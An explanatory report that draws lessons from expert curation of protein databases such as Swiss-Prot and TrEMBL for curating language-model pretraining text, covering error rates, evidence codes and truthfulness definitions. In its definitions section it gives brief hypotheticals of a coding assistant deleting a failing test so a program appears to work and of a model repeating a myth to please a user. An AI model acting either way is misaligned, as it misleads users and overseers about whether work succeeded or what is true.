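# What expert curation of scientific databases teaches about curating pretraining data for truthful models

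## Expert-curated databases, automatic annotation and pretraining text

Biologists keep much of what they know about proteins in public databases. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and their order is its sequence. New sequences arrive far faster than laboratories can work out what the proteins do, and database teams have dealt with the backlog in two ways. In expert curation, trained specialists read the evidence and write or check each entry. In automatic annotation, software fills in the entry without a person checking it, usually by copying what experiments have shown about a similar protein. Both methods have been used for decades on the same kind of material, so researchers can compare their error rates, their costs and how much each leaves out.

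Developers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, face a related choice. A language model learns from a very large body of text called its pretraining corpus. Most of this text comes from the web, where accurate information is mixed with errors, rumours and fabrications. Would a model be more truthful and better behaved if experts selected its text with something like the care that biologists give to their best databases, and how much knowledge or skill would it lose? Biological databases provide evidence of what curation achieves, and experiments on model training help test whether the same lessons apply to language models.

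### What a protein database holds

The UniProt Knowledgebase (UniProtKB) is the main public collection of protein knowledge. The European Bioinformatics Institute, the SIB Swiss Institute of Bioinformatics and the Protein Information Resource in the United States run it together (Allueva y Álava, 2026, *European Commission grants €57 million to critical open data resources*). Every entry must have an amino acid sequence, a protein name or description, the species the protein comes from and citations, according to dkNET's catalogue page *UniProtKB*.

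The rest of an entry consists of annotations, the statements attached to the sequence. They may cover the protein's role in a particular kind of cell, its three-dimensional structure, its location in the cell, the molecules it interacts with and the effects of variation in its sequence. Each statement carries an evidence code, a label for the kind of evidence behind it. A reader can trace the statement back to a publication, a rule for transferring annotations or an algorithm, as *Exploring protein glycosylation across GlyGen, UniProtKB, and related knowledgebases for data integration* explains. This record of where a statement came from is called its provenance.

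The entry for the human enzyme BLVRB shows how detailed expert curation can be. Biologists had long known that BLVRB helps to break down heme, the iron-bearing part of haemoglobin, in the fetus. Then a new paper showed that it also attaches a small chemical group to other proteins and so dampens the cell's response to insulin. Bateman, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *UniProt*, describe how curators updated four entries to reflect the paper. They wrote a plain-text summary, added terms from standard vocabularies and defined the new reactions in the BLVRB entry, then marked the affected sites in the entries for three target proteins.

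UniProtKB has two sections. In the reviewed section, Swiss-Prot, an expert has added and evaluated the information in each entry. The Swiss biochemist Amos Bairoch built it from older American sequence collections, and its first release came out on 21 July 1986. The release of 4 November 2026 contains 576,073 entries, which draw on 314,855 different references, according to Expasy's *UniProtKB/Swiss-Prot protein knowledgebase release 2026_04 statistics* (2026).

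An expert can review a protein's entry even if no one has studied that protein in the laboratory. Only 21.2% of Swiss-Prot entries rest on direct evidence that the protein exists. For 66.9%, curators infer its existence from a related protein. These percentages concern existence, but descriptions of function can also rest on predictions, which the expert judges. Bateman and colleagues describe reviewed entries as summaries of experimentally verified or computationally predicted information.

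Software annotates the entries in TrEMBL, UniProt's unreviewed section. UniProt (2026) counted 202,556,314 of them on 28 January 2026, about 350 for every entry in Swiss-Prot. TrEMBL has since shrunk, because UniProt planned to keep only about 141.1 million entries across both sections, according to Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder (2026) in *UniProt data pruning and the growing invisibility of the dark proteome*. That would still leave more than 240 automatic entries for each reviewed one, so an entry picked at random would nearly always be one that nobody has checked. Reviewed entries are more reliable, and Karp (2026) found in *Assessment of the impact of manual curation in BioCyc* that automatically annotated genomes improve substantially when curators go over them.

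### Archives and knowledgebases

UniProtKB is a knowledgebase, whereas GenBank, the US National Center for Biotechnology Information's collection of DNA and RNA sequences, is an archive. Researchers submit sequences to GenBank with their own interpretation, and the record preserves both as submitted. According to Pop, Attwood and colleagues (2025), in *Biological databases in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, archives check entries for errors only at submission, while knowledgebases need constant work to stay consistent with current biology. They add that many collections fall somewhere between the two.

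An archive can therefore hold implausible records for years. A 2024 analysis, *How Trustworthy Are the Genomic Sequences of SARS-CoV-2 in GenBank?*, found at least nine coronavirus genomes with collection dates between 2021 and 2024 that were identical to the reference genome from December 2019. Because viruses mutate as they spread, the earliest of the nine, from March 2021, should have accumulated about 25 mutations in the 454 days since the reference sample. The chance of seeing none is roughly one in 80 billion. The most likely explanation is that the sequences are mislabeled.

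Existing entries in a knowledgebase keep changing. Swiss-Prot gained only 332 sequences between its third and fourth releases of 2026, yet annotations changed in 506,048 entries, or 88% of the total. No staff could reread the literature on half a million proteins in that time, so most of these changes must be systematic edits applied across the whole database.

### How a language model is pretrained

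Pretraining is the first and largest stage in making a language model. Software first cuts the corpus into tokens, units of text that are on average a little shorter than an English word. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given a sequence of tokens from a document, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of 4.6. The program shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty, then moves on to the next batch of text. After training on enough text, the model can continue almost any kind of document, and to do that well it must have learned a lot of grammar,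 facts and reasoning.

The pretraining penalty does not depend on whether the text is true. If a web page states that humans use 10% of their brain, the model receives a lower penalty for predicting the myth than for predicting the correct figure. Developers later train the model on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers, which can discourage falsehoods. The choice of corpus affects the first stage, pretraining.

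OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, on about 300 billion tokens, roughly four-fifths of them from web pages. Alibaba trained its 2025 Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need more than 600,000 years to read that much. Developers select text with quality filters, which are rules or classifiers that determine which documents stay in the corpus. Nearly all pretraining text is therefore comparable to the protein entries in TrEMBL, which are annotated automatically and not reviewed by experts, and much of it has had less scrutiny than those entries.

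### Accuracy, truthfulness, honesty and alignment

People often use these four words as if they meant the same thing, and a curated corpus could improve one without touching the others.

Factual accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. A model that replies "I don't know" when a user asks for the capital of Australia loses accuracy. Truthfulness is how far a model avoids stating falsehoods, so the same reply does not make it less truthful. A model is honest if it says what its internal state represents as true. A model that represents the claim that people use only 10% of their brains as false, but repeats it to please a user, is dishonest. If it represents the claim as true and repeats it, it is honest but untruthful. An aligned system tries to help the people it works for achieve their goals. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test so that the program appears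 to work, and openly reports the deletion, is misaligned even though it has said nothing false.

This report uses the definitions of truthfulness and honesty from *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021). A system is truthful if, whenever it states S, S is true. It is honest if, whenever it states S, it believes S. An honest system whose beliefs are all true is therefore also truthful. A system that never says anything meets both conditions, so a truthfulness score means little unless we also know how many questions the model was willing to answer.

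Evans and colleagues recommend enforcing truthfulness rather than honesty alone, because an outside examiner can check a statement against the world without first settling what it means for a machine to believe something. They also warn that if training rewards a falsehood and punishes only dishonesty, a system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood. Since no system can be right every time, their proposed rule forbids only "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that the system could feasibly have recognised as such.

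Work on this subject often refers to two tests, TruthfulQA and SimpleQA. TruthfulQA measures how often a model avoids repeating popular misconceptions, using 817 questions that many people answer wrongly. SimpleQA, which OpenAI published in 2024, measures factual accuracy on 4,326 short questions with a single undisputed answer, and counts wrong answers separately from refusals. A model that knows which common beliefs are myths can do well on TruthfulQA but still do badly on SimpleQA, because most SimpleQA questions are about obscure details.

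### The proposal to curate training text

*Truthful AI* also makes an early and fairly specific case for changing the text models are trained on. GPT-3 had given the answer that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Evans and colleagues argued that a larger model of the same kind would make the same mistake, because its training rewards repeating what people commonly write. They called the argument speculative and suggested three changes to the training text.

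One proposal for curating pretraining data was to write new texts and filter existing ones, giving more weight to textbooks, academic papers, legal texts and discussions among scientists, and less to unreliable material. Another was to include texts whose truthfulness has been judged, either by social media users who flag false posts or by people hired to do so. A third was to attach information that helps show whether a statement is true, such as maps, sensor readings or database records. The counterparts in protein databases are expert review, evidence codes, and links from entries to the experimental data behind them.

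Evans and colleagues suggested trying these ideas but did not think they were obviously the best use of effort. Changing the corpus is expensive, and a model that has read widely may already have learned to distinguish well-supported claims from weak ones. In that case, careful prompting or a little further training might be enough to make it act on the difference. If a model can learn to tell good sources from bad by reading both, removing the bad ones could discard useful training data. Evans and colleagues also doubted that truthfulness learned on one kind of text would carry over to another, such as from scholarly questions about politics to an argument on Twitter. They expected AI systems to eventually write most of the web, which would make filtering for accuracy harder.

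### How far the two cases match

Biologists have long had that last worry. Software annotates new sequences using database entries, many of which were annotated by other software, and Pop and colleagues call this a "self-feeding loop". A similar loop has begun to form in web text, as models learn from pages that earlier models wrote. Both fields also have a small body of carefully checked material inside a much larger unchecked one, and the checked part grows slowly because people have to read the material to check it.

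Provenance also tends to get lost in both. Protein databases record it with some care, but Pop and colleagues are unsure whether the people who assemble training data regularly use it. At least one recent paper, *BioMatrix* (2026), which presents a model trained on biological sequences, structures and text, used both Swiss-Prot and TrEMBL but dropped the evidence codes and citations from its TrEMBL entries. The model therefore had no label showing whether an annotation in those entries came from an experiment or a guess by software. Most web pages also lack such labels.

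The differences between databases and pretraining corpora are at least as large as the similarities. Biologists look up database entries, so a wrong entry misleads whoever consults it or copies from it. When curators correct the entry, the next reader sees the correction. A pretraining document shifts a model's parameters rather than being looked up, and the model generalises from all its training text. The effect of any one page may be negligible among millions of others, or it may appear in an answer on another subject. Deleting the page afterwards does not change a model already trained on it. Pop and colleagues point out that working out how much a single data point contributed to such a system's output is still a research problem.

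Pretraining text is also more varied than database annotations. An annotation is a discrete claim that an experiment can in principle settle, while a corpus mixes such claims with novels, jokes, court pleadings, political argument, recipes and computer code. The false statements in a detective story, for example, are not errors. Someone also has to decide what counts as reliable where informed people disagree, and Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could capture any body with that power.

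Gaps in a database also have different consequences from gaps in pretraining text. When a biologist searches a database for a protein it leaves out, the search returns nothing, and the biologist knows to look elsewhere. A language model can still produce a fluent answer about a subject that its pretraining text doesn't cover.

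## How expert curators build a record, and how often they are wrong

Swiss-Prot's curators are biologists, biochemists and chemists, generally with a doctorate and laboratory experience. *The art of biocuration* reports that about 70 of them worked on the database around its thirtieth anniversary. *Benchmarks for measurement of duplicate detection methods in nucleotide databases* describes the six steps they follow to build an entry. Curators merge duplicate records of a sequence, run prediction programs and check the output, read the literature, extend the work to related proteins, link each statement to its source, and check the finished entry.

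The human protein SIRT5 shows what curation involves when the literature is wrong. It belongs to the sirtuins, a family of enzymes with seven members in mammals. Biochemists had clearly shown that three of them remove a small chemical tag, the acetyl group, from other proteins. Annotators extended that description to the other four because their sequences are similar, although tests had found little or no such activity in them.

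The literature seemed to show that SIRT5 removes acetyl groups. A 2008 paper reported this activity in a test tube. In 2009 another group reported that SIRT5 switches on CPS1, an enzyme that helps the body dispose of ammonia, and concluded that it does so by removing acetyl groups. Biologists accepted this for years. *Expert curation in UniProtKB* (Poux, Magrane and colleagues, 2014) describes how curators rewrote the record after new experiments contradicted it.

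### Finding and sorting the papers

A curator usually starts by searching for a protein's name, and the search returns far more papers than the entry can use. To sort them, a process called triage, the curator scans the results, often reading only the abstracts, and then examines the promising papers in depth. In *On expert curation and scalability*, Poux, Arighi and colleagues (2017) asked five curators to classify every paper they evaluated during six months of routine work, a total of 4,680 papers.

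| Curator's decision | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable, and new to Swiss-Prot | 814 | 17% |
| Suitable, but already in Swiss-Prot | 584 | 12% |
| Usable, but not a priority | 641 | 14% |
| Outside the database's scope | 1,339 | 29% |
| Review or comment | 445 | 10% |
| Repeats what the entry already contains | 385 | 8% |
| Insufficient evidence | 313 | 7% |
| Large-scale screening study | 159 | 3% |

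The first two rows make up the 1,398 papers that the curators judged suitable. They rejected most of the others for reasons unrelated to whether the findings were true. Many papers mention a protein only as a marker. More than 22,000 papers concern the protein Ki-67, for example, and in most of them researchers use it to see how fast tumour cells are dividing. Poux and colleagues left such heavily studied proteins out of the count because they would have skewed it. Other papers repeat a known result. Curators found 77 redundant papers on the protein spastin, read most of them and added none. They also rarely use reviews, because they want to judge the original data and let readers trace each statement back to it. According to *The UniProtKB guide to the human proteome*, they used 15 of 285 indexed papers when they revised the entry for the enzyme CYP4F2.

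Only 7% of the papers failed because their evidence was too weak. Swiss-Prot's acceptance rate is therefore low mainly because its subject is narrow and its curators record each finding only once. A developer who kept 17% of the web to imitate Swiss-Prot would be copying a number that has little to do with accuracy.

Curators seem to apply the criteria consistently. Two of them independently sorted 500 papers drawn at random from PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature, and put more than 99% in the same category. That was an easy test, though, since 90% of the papers had nothing to do with the database's subject and only ten were left for full curation.

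Curators sometimes add a finding from a paper that earlier failed triage. In 2010 researchers reported that variants of the gene for the protein DENND1B are associated with asthma in children. Swiss-Prot's curators left the finding out because they thought the evidence was insufficient. Other groups later published new experimental results, and when the curators updated the entry in 2016, they added the finding and cited both the 2010 paper and a new one. Until then, the entry did not mention asthma. Waiting for confirmation keeps out some false findings, but it also delays some true ones for years.

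### Reconciling papers that disagree

The evidence on SIRT5 changed in late 2011, when two independent studies appeared. A crystal structure showed that the pocket in which the enzyme holds its target is much larger than an acetyl group needs. The researchers then tested two bulkier groups, malonyl and succinyl, and SIRT5 removed both efficiently. In mice without SIRT5, succinyl groups on CPS1 increased sharply while the level of acetyl groups stayed the same. The 2009 paper had correctly reported that SIRT5 activates CPS1, but it wrongly attributed the activation to the removal of acetyl groups, which its experiments had never shown to be the cause.

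Curators added the new activities to the human SIRT5 entry and kept the old one, with a note that it may not occur in living organisms. They filed each result under the species it came from, so the structure and enzyme tests went into the human entry, the results from mice lacking SIRT5 into the mouse entry, and the newly found modification sites into entries for cattle proteins. In the mouse entry for CPS1, they wrote a CAUTION note to warn readers that the reaction reported in 2009 does not happen in the living animal. They also attached the qualifier NOT to the standard term for removing acetyl groups, so that software can read the correction too. They drew on three key papers and added modification sites to 28 entries. Expasy counts CAUTION notes in 14,548 entries, or 2.5% of Swiss-Prot.

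Some researchers kept reporting the old activity. One group used an antibody that is supposed to recognise acetyl groups but, as the group acknowledged, also sticks to some related ones. The curators' first reaction was to omit the group's paper, but they eventually cited it to tell readers about the bias in the analysis.

A quality filter for pretraining text has no such option, because it can only keep a document or remove it. A filter that favoured peer-reviewed research would keep the 2009 paper, the 2011 papers and the later one with the unreliable antibody. The model would then be trained on their conflicting claims without a curator's judgement of which are correct. In Swiss-Prot, triage selected all of these papers for curation, but a curator corrected the record by comparing them and writing a new statement.

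Baillie Gerritsen and Blatter describe a similar history for Notum, a protein that restrains a signalling pathway during development. For more than 20 years, scientists thought it worked by cutting certain molecules on the cell surface. A curator went through over 100 papers and found that two were enough to give a full picture. Those two papers showed that Notum instead disables the signalling proteins directly, by removing a fatty acid from them. The curators updated the entries for ten species and moved the old account into a CAUTION section.

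### What an evidence code records

The most widely used evidence codes come from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary of terms for what genes and their products do. At EMBL-EBI, the European Bioinformatics Institute, curators read papers in full, including the supplementary material, and choose the most specific term that the paper proves. They then add the code. Four examples from Gene Ontology's *Guide to GO evidence codes* show the range:

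- IDA, inferred from direct assay: an experiment tested the point directly, for instance by staining cells with fluorescent antibodies to see where the protein is.
- IMP, inferred from mutant phenotype: researchers altered the gene and drew a conclusion from what changed in the organism.
- ISS, inferred from sequence or structural similarity: the protein resembles one whose function is already known.
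- IEA, inferred from electronic annotation: software assigned the term, and nobody reviewed the individual annotation.

UniProt takes its evidence codes from a larger catalogue, the Evidence and Conclusion Ontology. The catalogue's code for ISS is ECO:0000250, according to the wiki version of Gene Ontology's *Guide to GO Evidence Codes*. For each type of evidence, the catalogue has one code for judgements made by a person and another for those made by a program.

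None of these codes records how strong the evidence is. Two annotations can carry the same sequence-similarity code even if one rests on a 99% match along the whole protein and the other on a weak match to part of it. Experimental codes have the same limitation. Before 2011, SIRT5's supposed main activity would have qualified for IDA because researchers had measured it in a test tube, so a user who trusted only experimental evidence would still have been misled.

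### Three estimates of the error rate

Published error rates for expert-curated annotations range from under 2% to over 40%. Keseler, Skrzypek and colleagues (2014), in *Curation accuracy of model organism databases*, found the lowest rate. They studied EcoCyc, which covers the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, and the Candida Genome Database, which covers a group of yeasts. Doctoral-level biologists curate both.

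The checkers were scientists and doctoral students who did not work for the database they were checking. A web service gave them a gene at random. From that gene's page, they picked up to five statements with a cited paper, then looked for each statement in its paper. If it wasn't there, they recorded an error. They reported 21 errors in 633 statements. Database curators then reviewed the reports and, with the checkers' approval, reduced the count to ten, or 1.58%. The rate was 1.40% for EcoCyc and 1.82% for the Candida database. Because the samples were small, the 95% confidence intervals extend up to 2.79% and 3.64%.

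Keseler and colleagues dropped some of the error reports because the checkers had overlooked a fact that was in the paper. They also dropped four genuine citation errors, in which the cited paper did not contain the fact but another paper did, because these would not lead a reader to a false conclusion. Including these four would raise the error rate to 2.2%.

Several of the ten remaining errors came from details that are easy to miss. One curator credited the protein ArtQ, which is one part of a transport complex, with a function that only the whole complex could have, and marked the claim as experimental. Another recorded the wrong location in the cell for an enzyme because the paper described its activity in one section and identified the protein in another.

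The study has two weaknesses. The checkers chose which statements to test, so they may have favoured the kinds they understood best, and curators helped decide which errors counted. Even so, an earlier check of a different kind of data found a similar error rate of 3.8% (22 errors in 574 curated protein interactions).

Jones, Brown and Baumann (2007), in *Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO database sequence annotations*, estimated an error rate of 28 to 30% without checking any papers. They reasoned that proteins with similar sequences should carry similar Gene Ontology (GO) terms, and that errors would reduce the overlap. For each of 59,251 proteins, they searched for similar sequences, selected the match whose terms agreed best, and calculated the share of the match's terms that also appeared on the original protein. This share, which they called precision, averaged about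 0.758.

Next they replaced a known proportion of the terms with errors, in steps from 2% to 40%. Precision fell in a nearly straight line, by about 0.7 percentage points for each extra percentage point of error. To work backwards to the number of errors already present, they needed to know what the precision would be in a database with none. Nobody can observe that value, so they estimated it in two ways and got 0.882 and 0.851. The error rate is the distance from the observed precision to this ceiling, divided by the slope of the line:

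(0.882 − 0.758) / 0.706 ≈ 18%

(0.851 − 0.758) / 0.706 ≈ 13%

These estimates are for annotations that curators made without relying on sequence similarity. The same procedure gave 49% for annotations inferred from similarity, and 28 to 30% for the two groups together.

The result depends heavily on the ceiling. For the similarity group the slope was only 0.282, so lowering the ceiling by 0.03 would take about 11 percentage points off the 49%. One estimate of the ceiling assumes that, without errors, any two proteins with one term in common would share all their terms. Jones and colleagues call the assumptions behind this estimate "fairly gross approximations". The other estimate assumes that UniProt's own annotations are perfect. Their method also accepts only exact matches, so a correct general term on one protein and a correct specific term on another count as a disagreement.

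The difference between the groups is more believable than either number, because inferring an annotation from similarity adds a step that can go wrong. Curators at the European Bioinformatics Institute already avoided basing one similarity-based annotation on another.

The highest figures, 33 to 43%, come from Artamonova, Frishman and colleagues (2005), in *Mining sequence annotation databanks for association patterns*. Jones and colleagues wrongly cite them as the error rate of Swiss-Prot. Artamonova and colleagues used software to find statistical regularities in Swiss-Prot. For example, of 1,433 proteins labelled with both "alternative splicing" and "transmembrane", 1,417 come from eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The other 16 come from viruses and are correct. Other exceptions to such rules are mistakes, so the researchers collected the exceptions to rules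 that held at least 97% of the time.

Swiss-Prot's staff corrected 23.5% of these exceptions over the next three releases. An experienced annotator examined a sample of the rest and found more errors. Combining the two results gave an estimate of about 43% for the share of all exceptions that involved an error. The 33% applies only to exceptions to rules linking two fields that should contain the same information. Both percentages describe entries that already looked suspicious, so they probably overstate the error rate of the whole database.

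The number of exceptions also cannot be converted into a number of mistakes. One entry broke 104 rules because a single feature was missing. The study covered only keywords and other standardised fields, not the free-text descriptions of function.

Of the Swiss-Prot errors that the annotator confirmed, 86% were omissions and 14% involved a wrong label. Sometimes the missing information appeared in another field of the same entry. For example, one entry listed the cell nucleus as the protein's location in a comment but lacked the keyword "nuclear protein". If the same 14% held for all the errors, about 6% of the suspicious cases would contain a wrong label. This fits Swiss-Prot's near-zero rate of wrong functions in well-studied enzyme families.

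The same method gave different results for PEDANT, a database annotated by software, where about 68% of the exceptions were errors and only 30% of those errors were omissions. In *Applying negative rule mining to improve genome annotation*, Artamonova, Frishman and Frishman (2007) attribute the missing labels in Swiss-Prot to its cautious annotation. The same caution explains why DENND1B's entry did not mention asthma for years.

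The three studies are therefore compatible. Curators seldom make mistakes when they read a paper and record its findings. Entries are more often incomplete than false, and annotations based on similarity to another protein deserve less trust than those based on an experiment.

### Fidelity to the paper and truth about the protein

Keseler and colleagues measured whether statements matched the papers they cited. If an EcoCyc entry had accurately summarised a paper as mistaken as the 2009 one on CPS1, the checkers would have marked the entry correct. The researchers asked whether a database is wrong when it accurately records a finding that later work has disproved, but they did not settle the question. Their test also did not cover facts that curators had missed, or statements that were correct but vaguer than they could have been.

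How much this matters depends on how often the papers are wrong. In their account of SIRT5, Poux and colleagues cite two attempts to reproduce published research. Scientists at the drug company Amgen could reproduce only 6 of 53 landmark cancer studies, and a group at Bayer could reproduce about a quarter of the studies it tested. A failed replication does not prove that the original finding was false, and these studies may not be typical of the ones curators use. But papers could easily be wrong more often than curators are. If one finding in ten were false and curators miscopied 1.58% of findings, about 11% of the statements in the database would be wrong, and most of those would be accurate copies of false findings.

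None of the three studies measured how many false findings curators catch. Curators do catch some by comparing several papers on the same protein and noticing warning signs, such as a report of activity in an enzyme that lacks the part needed for it. Retractions help less, since journals withdraw only about 0.2% of papers a year. User reports are also infrequent, at roughly one every two months for EcoCyc and one or two a year for the Candida database.

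People who select training text for language models face the same limit. An expert can check that an encyclopedia article reflects the research it cites, but the article will still repeat any errors in that research. Careful selection removes misquotations and made-up claims much more reliably than it removes mistakes that the experts share.

Such mistakes are hardest to find when no other paper contradicts them. The SIRT5 discovery suggests that some sites earlier researchers identified as carrying acetyl groups may instead carry malonyl or succinyl groups. Curators know this, but they cannot tell which sites are affected without new experiments.

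## How automatic annotation works, and how often it is wrong

For most proteins in TrEMBL, there are no papers for a curator to read, so software annotates them using only the sequence and the species it came from. Proteins that descend from a common ancestor usually have similar sequences and often do similar work. So if a new sequence resembles that of a protein biologists have studied, the software copies the studied protein's annotation to the new entry. Biologists call this annotation transfer.

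### From a sequence to an annotation

The simplest way to find a relative is a similarity search. A program such as BLAST compares the new sequence with those in a database and scores each match by how many amino acids are identical or chemically alike. It also estimates how many equally good matches would occur by chance. If the best match passes a threshold, the software copies its description to the new sequence. But that match may be a distant relative, and its description may itself have been copied. *Annotation Error in Public Databases* (Schnoes, Brown and colleagues, 2009) described similarity search as the most common method of the time and arguably the least accurate.

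A family model draws on many known proteins instead of one. Researchers line up the sequences of a family's confirmed members and record which amino acids occur at each position, and how often. The usual result is a hidden Markov model, a statistical profile of the family. A program then gives each new sequence a score in bits:

score = log₂ (probability of the sequence under the family model ÷ its probability under a model of random sequences)

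A score of 10 bits means the sequence is about 1,000 times as probable under the family model as under the random model. UniProt runs its sequences through InterPro, a classification tool built on such models. InterPro sorts proteins into superfamilies, families and subfamilies (Bateman and colleagues). It also finds domains, the sections of a protein that fold and work as units.

Rules convert a family match into an annotation. In UniRule, experienced curators write the rules and test them on experimental data from expertly annotated entries, according to UniProt (2015). Each rule lists conditions, such as membership of a certain InterPro family. A sequence that meets them receives the rule's annotations, which can include a name, a reaction, a pathway, and a location in the cell. *Testing the Capability of Embedding-Based Alignments on the GST Superfamily Classification* describes a rule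 that names a protein "glutathione S-transferase" and adds the code for its reaction if the sequence contains the required motifs or domains.

In a newer system, ARBA, software writes the rules as well. It searches Swiss-Prot for combinations of InterPro family and species group that regularly accompany a particular annotation. ARBA launched with about 23,000 models, according to UniProt (2020). When UniProt added family signatures from another database, ARBA generated 9,141 new rules and almost 120 million predictions, about 13,000 per rule. A curator can check a rule but not 13,000 predictions, and a mistake in the rule puts the same wrong statement into every entry it covers.

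### ProtNLM, a language model that names proteins

Some sequences don't meet the conditions of any rule. UniProt used to list more than 50 million proteins as "uncharacterized protein", according to EMBL-EBI's *Natural language processing for rapid protein annotation*. In 2022 UniProt began naming them with ProtNLM, a language model from Google Research. The model works much like a translation program, taking in an amino acid sequence and producing an English name.

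Training began with about 30 million unlabelled sequences. The model later learned from sequences paired with their names in Swiss-Prot and TrEMBL, so software had produced some of its examples. The developers removed or rewrote names they thought unsuitable. A later version also takes the organism's name as input, which makes it less likely to call a bacterial protein a "capsid protein", a name normally used for viral proteins.

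By 2024 ProtNLM had named more than 28 million proteins. Each prediction has a score that estimates how probable the name is, given the sequence. The score comes from patterns in the training data, without any check against an experiment. In UniProt's *How artificial intelligence can help us annotate protein names* (2022), the developer Andreea Gane warns that predictions can look plausible and still be incorrect. They are also hard to check. A protein can have several correct names, so a mismatch with the database is not always an error, and an expert may be unable to judge a name for a protein that nobody has studied.

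In *Uncovering new families and folds in the natural protein universe* (2023), Durairaj, Waterhouse and colleagues looked for signs that the first release was inventing names. They reasoned that a model guessing at unfamiliar proteins would give many different names to close relatives, so they grouped proteins by sequence similarity. Name diversity averaged 19% in groups with almost no existing annotation and 10% in groups with nearly complete annotation. The difference is consistent with invented names, but the evidence is indirect, and most groups of both kinds were named fairly consistently.

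UniProt leaves out ProtNLM names that score below 0.2, and this threshold seems to help. *Functional annotation of a divergent genome using sequence and structure-based similarity* compares ProtNLM's names with annotations that researchers made from sequences and predicted structures and then checked by hand. The two sets agreed for 42% of the genes and differed for 33% (1,009 genes). For 639 of those, ProtNLM's score was below the threshold, so UniProt would not have published the name. The researchers had left the proteins from the other 370 uncharacterised. ProtNLM gave a domain description for 229 of these, and nobody can say how many of the descriptions are right without experiments.

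### Why similar proteins can do different work

All these methods assume that similar sequences have similar functions. This assumption often fails for enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions. New enzymes commonly evolve from spare copies of old genes. One copy keeps the original function while mutations change the other. Much of the sequence may stay the same because it holds the protein in shape, while changes to a few amino acids in the active site alter the reaction. A superfamily is a set of enzyme families that share an ancestor and some of their chemistry but may catalyse quite different reactions.

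One group of related enzymes removes electrons from small molecules called 2-hydroxy acids. Some members pass the electrons to oxygen, some to the protein cytochrome c and others to a quinone, another small molecule. Biologists count these as different functions. Rembeza and Engqvist (2021) point out in *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation* that the seven amino acids that bind the acid and carry out the reaction are the same throughout the group. Software could therefore find all seven and still choose the wrong function.

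### Testing 37 enzyme families

Schnoes and colleagues measured how often this kind of confusion leads to a wrong entry. They selected 37 enzyme families, in six superfamilies, from an expert-curated database. Earlier experiments had identified the amino acids each family needs for its reaction, and all but two families had at least one crystal structure.

In February 2006 they downloaded four databases: Swiss-Prot, TrEMBL, GenBank's protein collection NR, and KEGG, which covers metabolic pathways. They searched for entries that named one of the 37 functions and ended up with 7,255 sequences. They then put each sequence through four steps and counted it as misannotated if it failed any of them:

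1. The sequence must match the model of the right superfamily.
2. It must match the model of the specific family named in the annotation.
3. It must contain the amino acids that the reaction needs. The researchers checked apparent failures by hand and accepted substitutions that might still work.
4. It must score at least as high against the family model as the lowest-scoring confirmed member of the family.

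In Swiss-Prot, the error rate was close to 0% for most families, although a few had quite high rates. In the other databases, Schnoes and colleagues found average error rates of 5% to 63% across superfamilies. The enolase superfamily had a rate of 24% in NR and 22% in both TrEMBL and KEGG. The haloacid dehalogenases had the highest rates, at over 60%. Curated and automatic annotation had nearly the same error rate for the terpene cyclases, at 4% in Swiss-Prot and 5% in NR.

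Error rates varied widely between families, which the averages don't show. Within the enolase superfamily, NR had no errors among the proteins labelled fuconate dehydratase, but 90% of its mandelate racemase labels were wrong. The error rate exceeded 80% in at least one database for ten of the 37 families. Neither a family's size nor the diversity of its sequences predicted how many errors it had.

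The four steps rely on computer models, so the researchers also checked the results against experiments. Published results contradicted their judgment on only six of the 1,155 sequences they had marked as misannotated. In a blind test, the procedure correctly classified 26 of 27 proteins that other laboratories had characterised in the meantime.

The rates still do not apply to databases as a whole, because the study covered only enzymes, and only superfamilies whose members catalyse different reactions, where transferring annotations is especially difficult. The fourth step is strict, because a genuine family member fails it if its sequence is more unusual than that of any confirmed member. Looser cutoffs lowered the rates somewhat, but most of the failed sequences still failed. Schnoes and colleagues also ignored words such as "putative" and "probable", so an entry marked as a guess counted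 the same as one stated as fact.

Careful curation may explain only part of Swiss-Prot's lead, because the database has more than its share of well-known proteins, which are easier to annotate correctly. Its curators also made mistakes, such as listing one soybean protein as the enzyme glyoxalase I even though a laboratory had shown it to be a glutathione transferase.

### Overprediction

Of the errors in NR, 85% were overpredictions, meaning annotations more specific than the evidence supports. In these cases the software had usually found the right superfamily but named the wrong family within it.

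One protein in NR was annotated as galactonate dehydratase. It scored 126.6 bits against the model of that family, which means the sequence is about 10³⁸ times as probable under the family model as under the random one. This is overwhelming evidence that the protein is related to the family. But the lowest-scoring confirmed galactonate dehydratase scored 843.6 bits, and the NR protein is probably a gluconate dehydratase, a related enzyme that acts on a different sugar acid. The less specific annotation "member of the enolase superfamily" would have been correct.

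A few overpredictions begin when someone misreads a label. Pfam, a database of protein families and domains, has models named "mandelate racemase/muconate lactonizing enzyme" that match parts of proteins found throughout the enolase superfamily, in enzymes with many functions. Some entries in NR, TrEMBL and KEGG used the name without mentioning Pfam, so a reader would take it to mean one enzyme that carries out both reactions, which no enzyme in the superfamily does. Schnoes and colleagues excluded these entries from their error rates.

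### A laboratory test of one enzyme class

Rembeza and Engqvist made and tested proteins listed as S-2-hydroxyacid oxidases, enzymes that pass electrons from 2-hydroxy acids to oxygen. In 2017, the enzyme database BRENDA, which imports its predicted annotations from UniProt, listed 1,058 distinct sequences in this class. Only 17 had experimental support. Fourteen of those came from eukaryotes, while more than 90% of the whole class came from bacteria.

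The researchers selected 122 sequences from across the class, used the bacterium *E. coli* to produce the proteins, and obtained 65 in soluble form. They tested each soluble protein with six different acids, using a dye that detects hydrogen peroxide, a product of the expected reaction. Of the 65, 24 contained a domain found in every confirmed member of the class, and 14 of those 24 worked as oxidases. The other 41 proteins lacked the domain. Six of these reacted with only one acid, which suggested a different natural function, and 29 were inactive or showed no consistent pattern. Further tests confirmed four other enzymatic activities among the proteins without the domain.

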